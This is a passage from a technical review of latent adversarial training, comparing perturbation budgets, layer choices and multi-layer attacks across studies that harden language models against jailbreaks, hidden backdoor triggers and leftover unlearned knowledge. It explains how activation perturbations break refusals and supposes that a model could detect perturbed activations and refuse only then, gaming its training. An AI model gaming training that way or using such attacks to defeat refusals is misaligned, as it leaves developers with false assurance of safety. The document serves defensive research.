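An L2 budget sets the same limit in all these directions, so a given ε may have almost no effect in one direction and push the activation far off its plateau in another. A gradient search will tend to find the sensitive directions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that the boundaries between stable regions become sharper during training and as models get larger, so a small increase in ε could take an adversary from having almost no effect to completely changing the model's behaviour.

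### Effort spent on states that never occur

Each training step against an unrealistic state changes weights that the model also needs for real inputs. If the model needs extra rules to handle these states, it has less capacity left for ordinary tasks. The best evidence for this effect comes from image classifiers. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much training data to match the accuracy of normally trained ones. They attribute this to the networks having to learn seemingly random noise patterns in addition to the actual task.

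They also trained networks against an adversary limited to realistic changes, such as rotating a letter or altering its shape. This improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially when training data were scarce. For datasets without known transformations, they used a generative model to approximate the realistic images, and the benefit shrank where the approximation was poor. The results suggest that unrealistic examples, rather than adversarial training itself, cause much of the loss in accuracy. However, the networks were small, and no one can describe a language model's realistic activations as precisely as a set of rotated letters.

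Language models may also learn to detect that someone has perturbed their activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models could identify which of two copies of a sentence in a prompt had perturbed activations. The researchers ruled out that the models simply tracked how likely each sentence was, and speculate that they track how far the activations are off-manifold.

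During LAT, a model that can detect artificial activations could lower its training loss by refusing whenever it detects them, without getting better at recognising harmful requests. It would then resist the training adversary but still fail against a jailbreak written in ordinary text. The noise experiments did not test this possibility, but it is a reason to measure robustness with text attacks as well as latent ones.

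### Harmful requests that become harmless ones

A large budget can also make the training objective contradictory. Let h be a harmful request and b a harmless one with the same number of tokens. If f(b) lies within ε of f(h), the adversary can turn f(h) into f(b). The layers after the cut then receive the same activations as they would for b, so training the model to refuse h under this perturbation also trains it to refuse b, which it should answer.

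In a simplified example, all harmful requests are at 0 on a line, and harmless requests are normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The model must refuse at every point to which the adversary can move a harmful request.

| Budget ε | Model must refuse up to | Harmless requests in that region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |

With a budget of 1, the model can keep its boundary halfway between the clusters, at 2.5. A budget of 3 forces the boundary closer to the harmless cluster, so the model refuses some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With a budget of 5, the adversary can reach the centre of the harmless cluster, and a model that resists every permitted perturbation must refuse half of harmless requests.

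The layers before the cut can also change during training, and the benign term encourages them to move the clusters apart. If the clusters ended up 10 units apart, a budget of 5 would affect almost no harmless requests. But, as with embeddings, the model could also reach that distance just by making all its activations longer.

Real activations differ along thousands of directions, so two requests rarely produce the same activations, but a few directions may be enough to determine whether the model refuses. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found separate regions for refusing and complying along a single direction. When they moved the activation of only the first response token into the refusal region, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. They tested one request with a fairly strong perturbation, but the result shows that a change at one token can move a harmless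 request across the boundary between complying and refusing.

The type of attack should matter too. An untargeted adversary can succeed by making a harmful request look like any harmless one, while a targeted adversary must preserve the topic and hide only the signs of harm. The harmless requests most at risk from a targeted attack should therefore be those on dangerous-sounding topics. Sheshadri and colleagues found that targeted LAT reduced Llama-3's general performance more than untargeted LAT did, although this reasoning might suggest the opposite, so overlap with harmless requests is not the only cause of the loss.

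Refusal feature adversarial training is a more direct test. Its adversary removes the component most closely associated with refusal from the activations of a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse anyway. If the model could recognize harmful requests only by that component, this training should make it refuse many harmless requests too. But *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that the trained models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions. Although MMLU is an easy test because few of its questions resemble harmful requests, the result suggests that a model can use the rest of the activation to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

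### Keeping the adversary near real activations

The simplest remedy is to clip perturbed activations to the range of values in the batch. Casper and colleagues did this in all their attacks to reduce the risk of moving activations to an irrelevant part of the latent space. They report no comparison without clipping, so its effect is unknown. They describe a single range for all neurons, so one neuron with extreme values could make the limit very loose for the others.

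They also tested a bound that multiplies each entry of δ by the standard deviation of that neuron's activations within the batch, with a minimum so that nearly constant neurons can still change. With the same budget, a neuron with a standard deviation of 2 can move 20 times as far as one with a standard deviation of 0.1. They compared this bound with the ordinary one in all three tasks and found no clear difference.

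The shuffled activations suggest that such limits on individual neurons may not help much, because they cannot rule out unrealistic combinations of values. Every shuffled value came from a real activation, so clipping would leave it unchanged, and each neuron had its normal spread. The models still processed the shuffled activations differently from real ones.

In their Harry Potter unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to account for combinations of activation values. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and then whitened the space, rescaling it so that activations varied equally in every direction. They limited the perturbation in the whitened space and then converted it back to the original space. With a whitened budget of 1, an adversary could move 4 units in a direction where the standard deviation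 is 4, but only half a unit where it is 0.5.

Their baseline, WHP-C, trains the model on versions of the books with the distinctive details replaced, and trains it away from the original text. To test what the model still knew, they had GPT-4 score its completions of Harry Potter passages for familiarity with the books, where lower scores mean better unlearning. They repeated the test in Spanish, with a jailbreak prompt, with a summary of the series in the prompt, and with the first ten lines of the first book. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.467 on MMLU and between 0.463 and 0.705 on these four variants.

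| Measure | WHP-C | WHP-C with LAT | WHP-C, second setup | WHP-C with whitened LAT, second setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.456 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Familiarity: Spanish | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Familiarity: jailbreak | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Familiarity: summary | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.130 | 0.119 |
| Familiarity: opening lines | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.083 |

Ordinary LAT clearly improved unlearning, cutting familiarity by two thirds when the prompt included a summary, but it lowered MMLU by 0.017. LAT with whitening cut familiarity by only 8% with the same kind of prompt and raised MMLU by 0.008 over its own baseline. The two LAT models ended with practically the same MMLU scores, 0.439 and 0.440, so whitening's apparent advantage comes from its lower baseline.

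The second setup also used rank-64 adapters, small sets of added weights trained in place of the full weight matrices. Even the original unlearning method, which has no adversary, scored 0.437 on MMLU in this setup, down from 0.463 in the first, so something other than whitening, most likely the adapters, affected the results. Whitened LAT may also have preserved general performance simply because its adversary was weaker. A fairer test would use the same adapters in every run and compare whitened LAT with ordinary LAT at an ε that gives equally good unlearning.

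Whitening has two further limitations. Activations with the right mean and covariance can still be unrealistic, as the Gaussian fakes show. Whitening could also block useful attacks on backdoors. If a trigger never appears in the data used for PCA, activations may barely vary in the direction it affects, and a whitened budget would then allow almost no movement in that direction. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that whitening may suit unlearning especially well.

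Another approach restricts the adversary to directions that developers already associate with the unwanted behaviour. Refusal feature adversarial training does this, and *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes a variant that perturbs only selected parts of the activation, to limit the disruption to unrelated behaviour. The restriction keeps the adversary out of irrelevant states, but it requires developers to know which directions are relevant. Even along a well-chosen direction, a perturbation of the wrong size can produce an unrealistic state. In Gemma-2B, the values of harmless requests along the refusal direction are fairly close to zero, but in Llama-3-8B-Instruct they are not. Setting the value to zero would therefore imitate a harmless request much better in Gemma than in Llama.

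### The case for training on unreachable states

Casper and colleagues include unreachable states on purpose. They describe LAT as a relaxation of the search for bad inputs, meaning that it replaces a hard problem with an easier one that covers more cases. The original search is hard because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues make the same argument for perturbing embeddings, because a gradient search inside a ball avoids choosing among all those combinations.

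Let B be the set of states inside the ball and S the part of it that real inputs can reach. Since S lies inside B,

max over S of the loss ≤ max over B of the loss

A model that behaves well everywhere in B also behaves well in S, even if nobody knows which states belong to S. This generalizes the earlier argument about hidden triggers.

The inequality only works in one direction. An adversary's success somewhere in B does not mean that a prompt could cause the same failure, and Mishra and colleagues caution against treating successful steering as evidence of a vulnerability to prompts. The guarantee also depends on the model behaving well throughout B. In the two-cluster example with a budget of 5, it can do so only by refusing half of all harmless requests. If the benign term prevents that, the model will still fail in part of B, and some of those failures may be in S. The developer then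 has the drawbacks of training on unrealistic states without the guarantee.

Whether the added assurance justifies the extra refusals depends on what the extra states contain. In the example, raising the budget from 1 to 3 protects against triggers that move the activation by up to 3 units, but causes refusals on about 2% of harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if a hidden backdoor could cause serious harm. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 causes refusals on another 48%, which few developers would accept for a general-purpose assistant. If the main concern is a known type of jailbreak, the developer can train on real examples of it and use a smaller budget.

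Casper and colleagues found it difficult to interpret the size of a latent perturbation or choose it in a principled way. To help choose a budget, a developer could measure how far known jailbreaks or triggers move the activation of a request's last token, and how far harmful requests lie from the nearest harmless ones at the same position. If the first distance is smaller, budgets between the two are a reasonable place to start. If it is larger, no single L2 budget at that layer can cover the known attacks without also reaching harmless requests, and the developer needs another layer or a bound that varies by direction. Unknown triggers may move activations further than known ones, so the developer would still need to test the budget on attacks not used to set it.

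## Which single layer to attack

Moving the adversary to another layer changes what a perturbation can do and how much of the network is left to respond to it.

### What changes with depth

Suppose the adversary wants the model to treat a harmful request as a doctor's question. An adversary attacking the embeddings has to alter the word vectors so that later layers compute that conclusion, much as someone rewriting the prompt would. At a middle layer, the model may already represent the conclusion as a direction in activation space, so the adversary can add that direction to the activations directly.

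Depth matters in the same way for a hidden trigger. In Jermyn's RSA-2048 example, the adversary has to attack after the layer that checks for the factors but before the network uses the result to choose its output. In a real model, nobody knows in advance where these points are.

Later attacks also leave fewer layers that can learn to correct the perturbation. At the last layer there are none. Let h be the activation that enters the output layer, which scores each possible output a as u_a · h. The right output a leads a wrong output b by (u_a − u_b) · h, and a perturbation of L2 length ε can cut this lead by up to

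ε × ‖u_a − u_b‖

If the lead is 6 and u_a − u_b has length 2, any budget above 3 lets the adversary change the output. Training can widen the lead, but no later layer can recognise the perturbation and remove it. (The formula leaves out the rescaling that language models apply just before the output layer.)

Two studies of related methods also found late layers to be a poor place to intervene. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains a small correction to the activations at one layer as a defence. GCG attacks succeeded much more often when the correction was in a late layer than in an early or middle one, probably because the attack's effects had by then spread through many layers. However, that experiment varied the layer of the defence, not the layer of the adversary. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) added random noise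 to a language model during reinforcement learning to make training more stable. Noise on the output scores alone helped least, and on single-turn tasks noise in early layers could work better than noise in later ones.

The one advantage of late attacks is that they need less computation, because each search step runs only through the layers after the attacked one. In a 32-layer model, a step runs through 28 layers for an attack at layer 4 and eight for an attack at layer 24, so the later search needs less than a third of the computation.

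### Early layers in transformers, a late one in ResNet-50

Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those that did well on both ordinary and adversarial data. For the injury classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, they published the results for each layer they tried, averaged over three training runs. The perturbation budget was a fixed share of the activation norm in each batch.

Most early layers gave fairly good results, and layer 3 of 24 gave the best. With only three runs per layer, its lead over neighbouring layers could be partly due to chance. The sweep measured accuracy on ordinary passages and on passages people had written to fool a classifier. It did not measure trojan removal, so layer 3 may not be the best choice for that.

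The choice of layer also affects how to interpret the comparison with embedding-space adversarial training. On the human-written passages, Casper and colleagues report that LAT improved the area under the Pareto curve by 1.1% more than the embedding attack did. The LAT result came from the best of several layers, while the embedding attack could be applied at only one place, so some of LAT's small advantage may come from this selection.

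For Llama-2-7B-chat they chose layer 4 of 32, the same relative depth of one eighth, but they give no layer-by-layer results for this model. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values instead of the residual stream, from which each attention layer computes these vectors. Queries and keys determine which tokens a token draws information from, and values carry that information. Perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better. One plausible reason is that a change to one layer's queries reaches the rest of the network only through that layer's attention output, whereas every later layer reads a change to the residual stream directly.

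In ResNet-50 they attacked after the last residual block, where only an averaging step and one linear layer remain. This is close to the last-layer case above, so most of the protection probably came from changes to the layers before that point. Models trained with LAT still made up the whole Pareto frontier, and on the 18 unfamiliar image attacks, LAT improved the area under the curve 68% more than training with pixel attacks did. However, the baseline was weak, because pixel-level training made most of their models more vulnerable to these attacks.

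Casper and colleagues do not explain why the best layer to attack was early in transformers and late in a convolutional network. An earlier study of image classifiers also found deep layers useful, up to a point.

### Depth in image classifiers

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, attacked the hidden layers of classifiers that had already been adversarially trained on pixels. The classifiers were much easier to fool through these layers than through the input layer. This vulnerability generally grew with depth, then shrank in the last few layers.

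They fine-tuned the models for one to five more epochs (passes over the training data) on a loss that combined a pixel attack with a PGD attack at one hidden layer. To set the budget, they measured how far pixel attacks moved the activations at that layer. With h_i(x) as the activation of image x at layer i, and x_adv as the attacked image, the budget is

εᵢ ∝ average of ‖h_i(x) − h_i(x_adv)‖_∞

This ties the latent budget to changes that real inputs can cause, and it adjusts automatically to the size of the activations at each layer.

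On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, robustness rose as the attack moved to deeper layers, then fell in the late layers. The table compares further pixel-level training with LAT at the best layer for each dataset. Accuracy is in percent, and the attack is PGD on pixels.

| Dataset | Best layer | Accuracy under attack: pixel training | Accuracy under attack: LAT | Ordinary accuracy: pixel training | Ordinary accuracy: LAT |
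|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| SVHN | 10 | 54.6 | 60.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 7 | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| MNIST | 2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 were essentially the same, yet the best layer to attack was 11, 10 or 7 depending on the dataset. The best layer for one task may therefore not be the best for another, even in the same architecture.

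The exact layer may not matter much. When Kumari and colleagues picked one of layers 5, 7, 9 and 11 at random for each training step on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 53.5%, almost the same as with layer 11 alone. The method of choosing the hidden-layer perturbation mattered more. Replacing the adversarial search with Gaussian noise gave 47.0%, no better than pixel training, and replacing it with a single-step attack gave 48.8%. All of these tests used pixel attacks similar to those in training, so they give no evidence about unforeseen failures.

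### Choosing the layer by intrinsic dimension

A sweep requires a training run for every layer. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable manifold-aware adversarial training (SMAAT), in which the layer is instead chosen by a measurement on the unmodified model. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), reports the experiments.

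The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the smallest number of variables that can describe them. Points along a bent wire have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each point. To estimate it, the method finds the two nearest neighbours of each activation and divides the larger distance by the smaller. If the intrinsic dimension is I, this ratio μ has the probability density

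I × μ^−(I+1)

Half of the ratios then lie below 2^(1/I), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and about 1.04 for 20. The two distances get closer to equal as the number of dimensions grows, so we can infer I from the observed ratios. Dividing I by the number of entries in the activation makes layers of different widths comparable.

When this share is low, most directions lead away from real activations, so an adversary will tend to produce unrealistic states. Altinisik and colleagues want such states because they conjecture that off-manifold examples make a model more robust, while on-manifold ones improve its ordinary accuracy. They therefore attack the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension to get more off-manifold examples. The results of Stutz and colleagues support the conjecture about accuracy. But seeking out unrealistic states makes sense only if the loss of ordinary accuracy stays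 small.

The layer this rule selects depends on the type of model. In BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders (models that read a whole text at once, typically to classify it), the intrinsic dimension's share of the activation falls with depth, so the rule selects the last layer. The share rises with depth in Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which generate text from left to right, and in the three image models measured, so the rule selects the first layer and SMAAT becomes ordinary adversarial training.

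Altinisik and colleagues perturbed the one vector that BERT and RoBERTa pass to the classification layer, and froze everything before it. The next table shows ordinary accuracy and average accuracy, in percent, under three attacks that replace words with similar ones. FreeLB++ is a form of embedding-space adversarial training.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary: standard | Ordinary: FreeLB++ | Ordinary: SMAAT | Attacked: standard | Attacked: FreeLB++ | Attacked: SMAAT |
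|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 34.2 | 47.1 | 73.5 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 30.5 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 3.8 | 18.1 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 15.7 | 39.9 | 82.6 |

The gains are very large for so small a change to the model. The earlier layers were frozen, so an attacked review produced the same final vector before and after training, and only the classification of that vector changed. Redrawing the boundary between classes may be enough to produce these gains. But these attacks choose word replacements by watching the classifier's confidence, so training that makes the confidence scores less informative could also stop them from finding replacements that would work.

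On AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial texts prepared in advance, SMAAT raised BERT's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.1% and RoBERTa's from 27.5% to 39.6%. It beat FreeLB++ by only about 2.5 points on each model, compared with 21 to 65 points in the table above. The smaller margin suggests some caution about SMAAT's advantage over FreeLB++, but the comparison is inconclusive because the tasks differ.

Altinisik and colleagues also trained small encoders as safety filters that detect harmful prompts before they reach a chat model. Detection of AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes rose from 0% to between 97.5% and 100%, but stayed at 0% with FreeLB++. The gains were less even on a larger and more varied dataset, where RoBERTa's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 96.8% but DistilBERT's rose only from 6.5% to 39.5%.

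They tested the depth rule on the Yelp data by attacking BERT at eight positions, from the embeddings to layer 12. Robustness rose with depth, and ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. They also attacked the last layer in two cases where the rule predicts little benefit, Llama-2-7B on a sentiment task and an image transformer on CIFAR-10. Both models were about as robust as after standard training.

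The two versions of the SMAAT paper give different figures for the reduction in GPU time. The 2025 abstract reports a reduction of 25–33%, while the 2024 version reports that SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the time, a reduction of 67–75%. The larger reduction fits the method better. If each search step takes about as much compute as a weight update, a search of two or three steps triples or quadruples the compute needed for training. Attacking the last layer removes nearly all of that extra compute, leaving a third or a quarter of the total. The 2024 version also reports that training ran about three times faster.

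### Training where the model is most fragile

Another way to choose a layer is to find where perturbations most easily break a model's refusals. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this by adding a random vector to the activation at one layer before the model generated each token. They repeated the test at every layer of 12 open models, using 100 harmful requests, and recorded how often the answer became harmful.

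Gu and colleagues rescaled each random vector to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it was added to. Those two numbers determine a vector's L2 length, so the perturbation is exactly as long as the activation, a relative budget of 100%. Adding a random vector of that length typically turns the activation by about 45°, though they describe such shifts as minor.

Attacks succeeded more often at some layers than others. In the three instruction-tuned models that were later retrained, the most fragile layer was between a third and just over half of the way through the network. But the measurement is noisy. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate at the most fragile layer was 42%, 56% or 65%, depending on the random seed.

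Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks, each labelled with its layer, and used 60% of them for training. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), adds a fresh random vector at the recorded layer and trains the model to still give its original safe answer. LAPT does not search for a damaging direction, so it is closer to the random-noise control of Casper and colleagues than to LAT proper. Training took 20 steps, which covers at most 160 examples with the reported batch settings.

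They then averaged the trained weights θ_a with the original weights θ_b:

θ = λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within five percentage points of the original. The table shows the results before and after, in percent. The third column is the success rate of held-out activation attacks, averaged over the most fragile layer and its neighbours. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests, and lower scores on them mean a safer model. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

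| Model | λ | Activation attacks | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 32 → 18 | 42.9 → 42.1 | 20.2 → 20.1 | 39 → 34 | 36 → 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57 → 22 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 19.7 → 16.1 | 76 → 75 | 72 → 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | 42 → 23 | 24.5 → 16.9 | 43.7 → 9.1 | 65 → 62 | 78 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29 → 9 | 7.4 → 1.9 | 62.8 → 15.7 | 91 → 87 | 84 → 84 |
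| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 40 → 19 | 38.8 → 33.3 | 62.0 → 14.7 | 41 → 50 | 68 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35 → 28 | 45.5 → 44.5 | 37.1 → 33.4 | 82 → 79 | 78 → 78 |

Every model resisted the activation attacks better, but the test used the same kind of noise as the training. On the two sets of requests, the improvement was large for Qwen2.5 and negligible for the smallest Llama base model. A judge model scored the answers, and in a check it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

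The CommonsenseQA scores are a poor measure of how much LAPT harms capability, because λ was chosen to keep their decline within a set limit. GSM8K is a better check. Accuracy on it fell by one to five points in five models and rose by nine in the sixth. In four of the six models, λ had to stay below 0.5, so larger shares of the trained weights must have lowered CommonsenseQA by more than the limit. Without the weight averaging, even 20 steps of training with noise this large could evidently harm capability substantially.

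Gu and colleagues did not train any model at non-fragile layers, so their results do not show that targeting fragile layers is what helped. They also built a stronger attack that follows the gradient. It raised the success rate at the most fragile layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41% to 82%, but they report no test of the retrained models against it.

### Whether the findings agree

The DeBERTa and BERT results disagree most. Both models are encoders and both sweeps involved text classification, but the best layer to attack was near the start of DeBERTa and at the very end of BERT. People wrote the adversarial passages used to test DeBERTa, while an algorithm swapped words to test BERT. The sweeps may also have differed in how much of the model they retrained. If the BERT sweep froze the layers before the attacked one, as the main SMAAT experiments did, attacking a deeper layer also meant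 retraining less of the model.

Differences in perturbation budget make the comparison even harder. Casper and colleagues scaled the budget to the activations in each batch. Altinisik and colleagues chose absolute values for each dataset, ranging from 0.03 to 0.6 for RoBERTa alone. Attacking each layer of both encoders with the same relative budget, and running both kinds of test, would show how much of the disagreement comes from layer depth.

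Results on image classifiers do not favor one depth either. Attacking deep layers worked in ResNet-50 and on most datasets in the 2019 study, but attacking the last layer of an image transformer achieved nothing. Kumari and colleagues kept a pixel attack in the loss throughout, which may have made up for weaknesses in the latent attack.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) has the most relevant sweep for chat models. It restricted a PGD adversary to one layer of Qwen3-8B at a time. Perturbing layers 8 to 16 of the model's 36 reduced attack success rates the most, and perturbing the embeddings or the final layers was markedly less effective. This is consistent with both the failure of the last-layer attack on Llama-2 and the argument that the useful layers lie between raw words and the choice of output.

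It does not fit the intrinsic-dimension rule, which selects the first layer for this type of model. Altinisik and colleagues found that layers with lower intrinsic dimension gave more robustness in layer-by-layer tests that included Llama-2. Sentiment may be easy to attack through individual words, while recognising a harmful request requires the model to combine them, so the best layer could differ between the two tasks.

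A developer training a chat model to refuse harmful requests could reasonably start by attacking a layer between one eighth and just under half of the way through the network. Layer 4 of Llama-2 is at the early end of this range, but Casper and colleagues chose it for making the model forget text and did not test jailbreaks. The Qwen3 result is therefore the better guide for refusal training, though it comes from one model and one training method.

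## Attacking several layers at once

A developer who doesn't know which layer matters most can attack several in the same training step, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in their jailbreak and backdoor experiments. This makes the perturbation budget harder to interpret, because each perturbation passes through the later layers and combines with those added there.

### How perturbations add up

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the existing vector in place. A perturbation added at layer 8 is therefore still there at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it. Suppose the adversary attacks layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 with a budget of ε = 6 per token at each (an invented figure). If every layer added the same output as it would without an attack, the final vector would shift by

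δ₈ + δ₁₆ + δ₂₄ + δ₃₀

The length of this sum is at most 4 × 6 = 24, which it reaches when all four perturbations point the same way. If they were perpendicular to one another, the length would be 6 × √4 = 12.

In this simplified network, the adversary would push all four perturbations in the same direction, because the loss would depend only on their sum and its gradient would therefore be the same at all four layers. Attacking four layers would then amount to attacking layer 30 alone with a budget of 24.

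A real layer computes a different output when its input is perturbed, and the difference can strengthen the perturbation or cancel part of it. The table uses invented percentages to show how much this matters if the perturbation changes by a fixed percentage between one attacked layer and the next.

| Change between attacked layers | Directions | Total shift after layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 24 |
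| None | Perpendicular | 12 |
| Shrinks by 20% | Same | 17.7 |
| Grows by 20% | Same | 32.2 |

The most damaging direction also changes with depth, so the four perturbations will usually align only partly. Attention carries information between tokens, so one token's vector can pick up perturbations from the others, and the answer's tokens shift even though the adversary perturbs only the request. Finally, the error correction that Finlayson and colleagues inferred would dampen a small perturbation, but a larger one might leave the stable region and grow.

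A developer who attacks four layers instead of one and keeps ε = 6 at each may therefore make the adversary about four times as strong. In the simplified network, each of the four layers would need a budget of 1.5 to keep the largest total shift at 6. Comparing one layer with four at the same ε mixes the effect of attacking more places with the effect of a stronger adversary.

### Earlier answers from image classification

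Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem a few years before Sheshadri and colleagues. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, approximated the perturbation that accumulates by the last hidden layer as

δ̂ ≈ Σₖ Jₖ δₖ

Here δₖ is the perturbation at layer k, and Jₖ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the last hidden activation changes when one entry at layer k changes slightly. If the layers did not react to the perturbations, as in the simplified transformer, every Jₖ would leave its perturbation unchanged and the formula would give the plain sum of the perturbations.

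The approximation holds only for small perturbations. It uses Jacobians computed on unperturbed activations, so it omits interactions between layers, such as a perturbation at layer 8 changing how the network responds to another at layer 16. These interactions grow with the budget, so the formula is least reliable for the strong adversaries that developers would most want to check.

The same reasoning gives each layer's share of the damage. In Park and Lee's method, the adversary moves every entry at layer k by ηₖ, in the direction that raises the loss. Together, these moves raise the loss by about

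Σₖ ηₖ × ‖∇ₖL‖₁

where ‖∇ₖL‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's entries at layer k, ignoring signs. Park and Lee used η = 8/255, or about 0.031, at the input and two hidden layers. If the three gradient sums were 20, 10 and 5 (invented figures), the attacks would add 0.63, 0.31 and 0.16 to the loss. Equal budgets can therefore have very unequal effects.

One backward pass yields the gradients at all three layers, so training took about as long as with a one-step attack on pixels. On three image datasets, the resulting classifiers were more robust than those from most other fast methods. Park and Lee also built a toy problem with one reliable feature and one fragile one. A classifier trained only against input attacks still relied on the fragile feature, while one trained against both input and hidden-layer attacks relied more on the reliable one. But adding the hidden-layer attack also made the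 adversary stronger overall, so a larger input budget might have had the same effect.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, gave each layer its own budget when training image classifiers to cope with blur, fog and similar damage. They started from a perceptual distance, which compares two images by their activations at several layers. An exact attack under this distance has to find a real image whose activations stay within one overall limit. Like LAT, their method perturbs the activations without requiring that any image produce them, and it replaces the overall limit with a separate one for each layer.

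Separate limits give the adversary more room. Applied to the four transformer layers with equal weights, an overall limit of 6 would mean

‖δ₈‖² + ‖δ₁₆‖² + ‖δ₂₄‖² + ‖δ₃₀‖² ≤ 36

An adversary that divides a shared limit evenly can use a perturbation of length 3 at each layer, so the total shift in the simplified network is at most 12. With a separate limit of 6 at each layer, the total shift can reach 24.

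Kireev and colleagues set the separate limits with the rule

εₗ = (1/l) × (dₗ / d_in) × ε

where l is the layer's depth, dₗ is the number of entries in its activation and d_in is the number in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. With ε = 0.1, a layer at depth 4 with 16,384 entries gets a budget of

1/4 × 16,384/3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 0.13

They chose the rule because it worked better than the alternatives they tried, including using the same budget everywhere and adapting the budget to each layer's statistics during training. They also tried attacking every layer, but got the best results from a smaller set of the input, the first convolution and the outputs of the residual blocks. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 74.6% after standard training, 83.4% with attacks on pixels alone and 84.1% with attacks on that whole set. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, adding attacks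 on hidden layers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 48.4% with pixel attacks alone.

The rule does not carry over well to transformers. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so if the embeddings count as the input, dₗ / d_in is always 1 and the rule reduces to ε/l. A budget of 6 at layer 8 would fall to 3 at layer 16, 2 at layer 24 and 1.6 at layer 30. With the illustrative activation lengths used earlier (10, 20, 40 and 60), these budgets are 60%, 15%, 5% and 3% of the activation length, so the late attacks would have little effect. Keeping these percentages constant would require a budget that increases with depth.

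### Four evenly spaced layers

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers, each with its own budget, typically gave better results than perturbing one. They settled on four evenly spaced layers by trial and error, using layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. They report no scores for the choices they rejected, so it is unclear how much four layers improve on one, or whether three or six would do as well.

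The two sets have no layer in common, which suggests that spreading attacks across the network matters more than choosing particular layers. With attacks every eight layers, at least one will probably be close to where the model forms the signal behind the unwanted behaviour.

Attacking several layers may also prevent a narrow repair. A model attacked only at layer 8 could learn to remove the perturbation in the next few layers and leave the later layers unchanged. A second attack at layer 24 comes after that repair, so the later layers have to become robust too. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test either explanation.

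The four layers probably do not contribute equally, since attacks on the final layers did poorly in the Qwen3-8B sweep. A developer could find out which attacks matter by dropping one layer at a time and retraining, with a new budget sweep for each set of layers.

Attacking the extra layers adds little computation. The gradient has to pass back through layers 30, 24 and 16 to reach layer 8, so one backward pass provides the gradients the search needs at all four. A developer who wants to cover several layers without letting perturbations accumulate can instead attack one randomly chosen layer per training step. Kumari and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, this worked almost as well as always attacking the best layer.

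### What hidden layers add to an embedding attack

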